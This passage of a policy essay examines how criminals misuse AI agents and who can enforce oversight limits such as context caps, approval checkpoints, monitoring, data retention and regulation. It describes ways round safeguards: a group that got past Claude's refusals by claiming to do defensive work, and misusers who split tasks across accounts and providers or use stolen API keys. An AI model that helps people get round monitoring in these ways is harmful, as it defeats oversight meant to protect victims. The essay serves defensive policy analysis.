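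In some cases, nobody needed to be present. One group ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect material from websites. One person in Bangladesh wrote a program that prompted Claude for fake news in batches of 15 headlines and three stories, and another that scheduled videos for publication. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Requiring the operator to approve each batch would have added only about 100 clicks. A lack of readers probably did more to limit the harm, since Anthropic found no evidence that the material reached a wide audience.

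The model sometimes objected when no person would. In an influence operation in the Central African Republic, Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected the people the operator wanted to name, but it didn't end the operation.

### How common these cases are

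Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report aren't typical, since it picked the most notable ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a better guide to frequency. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

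About 67% of the accounts used AI to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to others inside a network, which usually means an attack is already under way. Most of the account holders were using AI to prepare, and any attack that followed was probably largely their own work.

Guru and colleagues found no meaningful difference in risk between people who used only the chat interface, only the API (which connects a developer's software to the model) or only agentic coding tools. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, but this doesn't necessarily mean the agent carried out attacks, since a person can use it just to write a malicious program.

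Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also saw more people using AI during live attacks, including some with little skill.

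The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored 100. It used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each did. Its scaffold set it apart by connecting those techniques and letting the AI decide what to do next. The catalogue had no category for that, so the study can't show how many of the 832 people had handed over most of an attack to the AI, and the 6.5% is only a rough substitute for that number.

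The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail, so it misses anyone who avoided detection or used another company's model. It is a count of accounts rather than victims. Attacks that run with little supervision could be rare among misusers and still cause much of the harm, because each person who succeeds at one can reach dozens of organisations.

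## Who can keep these limits in place

The argument's last premise is that contexts stay short and checkpoints stay on when people use models for real work. Criminals won't keep to either limit voluntarily, so someone else must be able to impose them. The provider, the organisation that deploys the model and the government could each try, but they control different things.

### What a provider can see

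Providers have the most control over their own apps. Anthropic can link requests across sessions in Claude Code and follow a job from start to finish, and it decides which approval modes the program offers. It knows much less about the software that business customers build on its API. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "no reliable way" to group these customers' independent requests into sessions. It had to study tool calls one at a time, and couldn't always tell whether an action by Claude, such as ordering a financial trade, had real effects or was part of a simulation.

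Suppose a law allowed only one context per task. A provider could cap the size of each request, because it can count tokens. But it would also have to recognise when a new request continues an old task, and the request need not contain any sign of that. When the bookkeeper's agent gives eight clients' folders to eight sub-agents, the provider receives eight separate streams of requests, which could equally have come from eight bookkeepers at the same firm.

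The provider could make customers label each request with a task number. Honest customers would comply, but a fraudster would set up their scaffold to generate a new number for every context. The provider could also look for summaries and notes carried over from earlier contexts, but that would flag everyone who uses compaction or persistent memory, features that Anthropic itself offers.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic across sessions and accounts for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Such a system might detect that several contexts belong to the same attack. But it would not enforce a limit on work that looks ordinary, and most of the work in a fraud against pensioners looks like ordinary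 correspondence.

The organisation that deploys an agent is better placed to enforce these limits because its own scaffold creates the contexts. The organisation can record which contexts belong to which job, cap their number and require a second employee to approve certain actions. The bookkeeping firm could use such rules to guard against a dishonest bookkeeper, but they don't help when the deployer is a fraudster working alone.

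### Several accounts, several providers and stolen keys

Even a provider that could link all of a customer's requests would need to know who the customer was. The full record of the fraud against 300 pensioners came to about 3 million tokens. If a provider closed each account after 1 million tokens, the fraudster would need three accounts.

Stateful monitoring can sometimes connect accounts by comparing the texts they send, but each company can monitor only its own traffic. In the surprise-party example, a provider that saw all ten questions from one person could estimate about a 37% chance that the person was planning a party. If the person split the questions four, three and three among three providers, the provider that saw four would estimate only about a 0.08% chance.

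Providers could close this gap by pooling their records. After Anthropic disrupts an operation, it already shares intelligence with other companies and the authorities when it considers this appropriate. Pooling ordinary traffic to find new operations would be a much bigger step, because each company would have to give its customers' private conversations to its competitors.

A criminal can also use someone else's account. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request to identify its account. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole several of these keys during their break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain.

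A limit on contexts per customer would have counted the attackers' work against the company whose key they had stolen. An identity check would have failed too, since the real customer could already have passed it. The best chance of detecting this kind of theft is to notice a change in how the account is used, which requires some record of its earlier use.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The person running it chooses the scaffold, the number of contexts and whether there are any checkpoints. No provider receives the requests, so none can monitor them or close the user's account.

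In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If the lag were six months, and METR's 50% time horizon kept doubling every 129 days, the best open model's horizon would be a bit over a third of the best closed model's. That would be a handicap in a long, difficult intrusion. But the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted is now more than a year old, so attackers can probably download a model at least as capable as the one used in it.

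The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. But the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned suggest that closed models still have advantages for criminals, since hundreds of people risked using a monitored one. They may have wanted better results, or not wanted to rent and maintain expensive hardware.

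Limits on closed models therefore mostly delay misuse. When a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, restrictions can protect the public until an open model has the same ability. A few months may be enough to fix many of the software flaws that the new model can find, but not to make pensioners much harder to deceive.

### Identity checks and vetted access

An identity check connects an account to a real person or company. This makes a ban more effective, because the banned person can't register again with a new email address. The check also makes holding ten accounts harder for one person.

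Identity checks require everyone who signs up, including honest users, to hand over documents that the provider then has to protect. People without the right documents lose access, while determined criminals can borrow or forge an identity. Checking a company's identity also reveals little about which employee is using the account.

Vetted access applies a stricter check to fewer people. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is only for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the split between the previous versions, released in June 2026. Fable 5 could block questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said happened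 in under 5% of sessions.

The 5% figure is an average, and the burden falls unevenly. A bookkeeper might never trigger the safeguard, but someone who tests networks for a living could trigger it every day. Mishcon de Reya found in its own testing that Fable's safeguards interrupted security professionals during routine work that would not have helped an attacker. Some of these professionals can avoid the interruptions through vetted access to Mythos, but a small security company may find it harder to get approval than a large bank does.

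Some evidence suggests that the restrictions help. Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train another model. But the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted up to August, and Fable 5 came out only in June, so misusers had little time to adopt the new models and Anthropic had little time to catch those who did. The attackers in the report also did a great deal of damage with older models.

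### Keeping data for 30 days

Connecting requests over time requires storing them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company ordinarily deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. Some customers negotiated an exception called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and outputs after processing them.

With Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew the exception. Forrester reports that Anthropic required a new 30-day retention period for all traffic, overriding existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic would not train on the data and would log any human access to it.

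Anthropic has confirmed that it introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5. It explains that skilled misusers may split their work across several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and deletes it immediately would miss them.

A 30-day record would have covered all three weeks in which the ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key. It is less useful against patient people. Someone who asked one of the ten party questions every ten days would finish in 90 days, and the provider would never have more than about three of the questions on record at once. Extending the period to 90 days would catch this person, but it would also triple the private material in storage.

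For the bookkeeping firm, a month's retention means that another company keeps copies of its clients' receipts for that time. Larger customers told Anthropic that adding another trusted data vendor can require them to notify all of their own customers and change contracts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of them.

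Anthropic backed down less than three months after introducing the rule. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still analyses the records but sends warnings directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to look at the data. OpenAI had announced a system with a similar purpose, Private Safety Processing, the month before.

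Anthropic planned to phase in its system from the autumn and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready. On Amazon's cloud services, this arrangement covers internal use until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Anthropic's reasoning implies that sophisticated misuse is harder to detect in these accounts in the meantime.

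The new system should work well when a thief is using a company's key or an employee is selling its clients' folders. The company wants to stop both, and it knows far better than Anthropic what its staff should be doing. But if the company's managers are behind the misuse, the warning goes to the people responsible. That may be an acceptable risk for the large banks that helped design the system, but a much worse one for a new company. Keeping each customer's records separate may also make it harder to link the parts of an attack that uses keys stolen from two customers.

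### The pull towards longer unsupervised work

Anthropic dropped mandatory retention because its customers disliked it, even though it thought the policy made misuse easier to detect. Context limits and approval requirements face stronger pressure because they restrict what customers are paying for.

Willing reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 can carry out coding projects lasting several days with minimal oversight. The release also came with a 75% cut in what Anthropic charges when Claude refers back to information it has already processed. An agent's scaffold resends the earlier conversation with each call, so these charges can be a large part of the bill for a long task. If they made up 80% of the bill, the cut would reduce the total by 60%.

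Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, do the same kind of work for people who don't write software. A personal agent is most useful if it remembers its owner's affairs and deals with them while the owner is busy. It would save little time if it forgot everything at the end of each context or asked permission before sending every email. A company that imposed both limits would probably lose customers to one that didn't.

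By the end of 2025, Claude Code was working for longer stretches on its own. Its 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. Anthropic found that the increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were only part of the reason. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, supervision could shrink further even without better models.

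Some commercial pressure favours more control. Many of the companies that objected to data retention already monitor their employees for signs of wrongdoing, and wanted help monitoring agents too. They would rather use software to monitor agents continuously than have a person approve each step. Claude Code has similarly moved to automated approval by default.

In its February study, Anthropic also argued against requiring people to approve every action, warning that this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommended that rules focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in that position, but the experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw gives some independent reason to agree, at least when users are honest.

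### What three sets of rules demand

Governments and companies have begun to write human control into rules. Three examples are Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) and the Manchester Compact, an international agreement that the UK has proposed. None of them limits a model to one context, and the supervisor's role differs among them.

| | Article 14 | Microsoft's draft code | Manchester Compact |
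| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who supervises | People assigned by the organisation using the system | Authorised people or systems | Not yet settled |
| What they must be able to do | Understand, override and stop the system | Interrupt, correct and shut down the model, and audit its actions | Tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
| Misuse by the supervisor | Mostly outside its reach | Covered, if the model refuses | A stated concern, with no method yet |
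| Status in December 2026 | Law, but not yet applicable | Draft | Proposal |

Article 14 covers only systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists systems that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams and assess loan applications as examples. An agent that renames receipts probably falls outside this category, as do most general-purpose coding agents.

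Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though Green's review found that this bias persists even after training. Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action, so it fits Anthropic's recommendation fairly well.

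Under Article 14, oversight must aim to reduce the risks from a system's intended purpose and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses that the provider didn't intend but could have expected. For example, an employer might use a tool designed to sort applications for office jobs to choose nurses. A conscientious overseer could notice this and stop it. But Article 14 gives the overseer the controls even if the overseer is the one misusing the system.

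The exception is a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. A dishonest reviewer would then need a careless colleague or an accomplice. If one reviewer in 100 were willing to approve a harmful action, two chosen at random would both be willing in only one case in 10,000. The protection is weaker if the first reviewer can choose the second, and a fraudster working alone could pose as both. Using two reviewers also doubles the labour each decision takes.

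These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted it in summer 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the duties apply from August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

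The same amendments added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* describes them as covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The bans apply to using such systems as well as selling them, so users can't avoid them by supervising the system themselves.

Microsoft's draft code gives the model itself more responsibility. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide models from 2027. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the code has the highest authority, followed by the organisation that deploys the model, then the user. Under the code, models must never resist interruption or shutdown, or hide what they have done from human auditors.

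One clause comes close to a bounded session by requiring autonomous work to have an agreed stopping condition, after which the model may not continue or restart without new authorisation. This would help an honest user whose agent was running longer than intended, but a fraudster could give the new authorisation in seconds or start a new context with no sign of the earlier work.

The code's absolute limits do apply to a harmful user. *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they prohibit cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and producing deepfakes, and that they override what the user wants. *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* (Kovacs, 2026) adds that the code separates defensive security research from the capability to carry out attacks. The model would have to make that distinction from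 the text in its context, and the espionage group got past Claude by claiming to do defensive work.

The code also covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, including when other organisations deploy them, and not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. When Microsoft published the draft in September, it was not yet using it in training. It describes the code as a "north star" and not a guarantee of how models behave today.

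The Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth is that AI should be a force for good, "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

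That makes misuse an explicit concern, but the proposal doesn't yet specify who would keep AI from these people or how. Independent experts could test whether a provider detects split tasks or stolen keys. They would have much less influence over someone running a downloaded model at home, unless the compact also covered the developers who publish the weights. The UK hopes to secure the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
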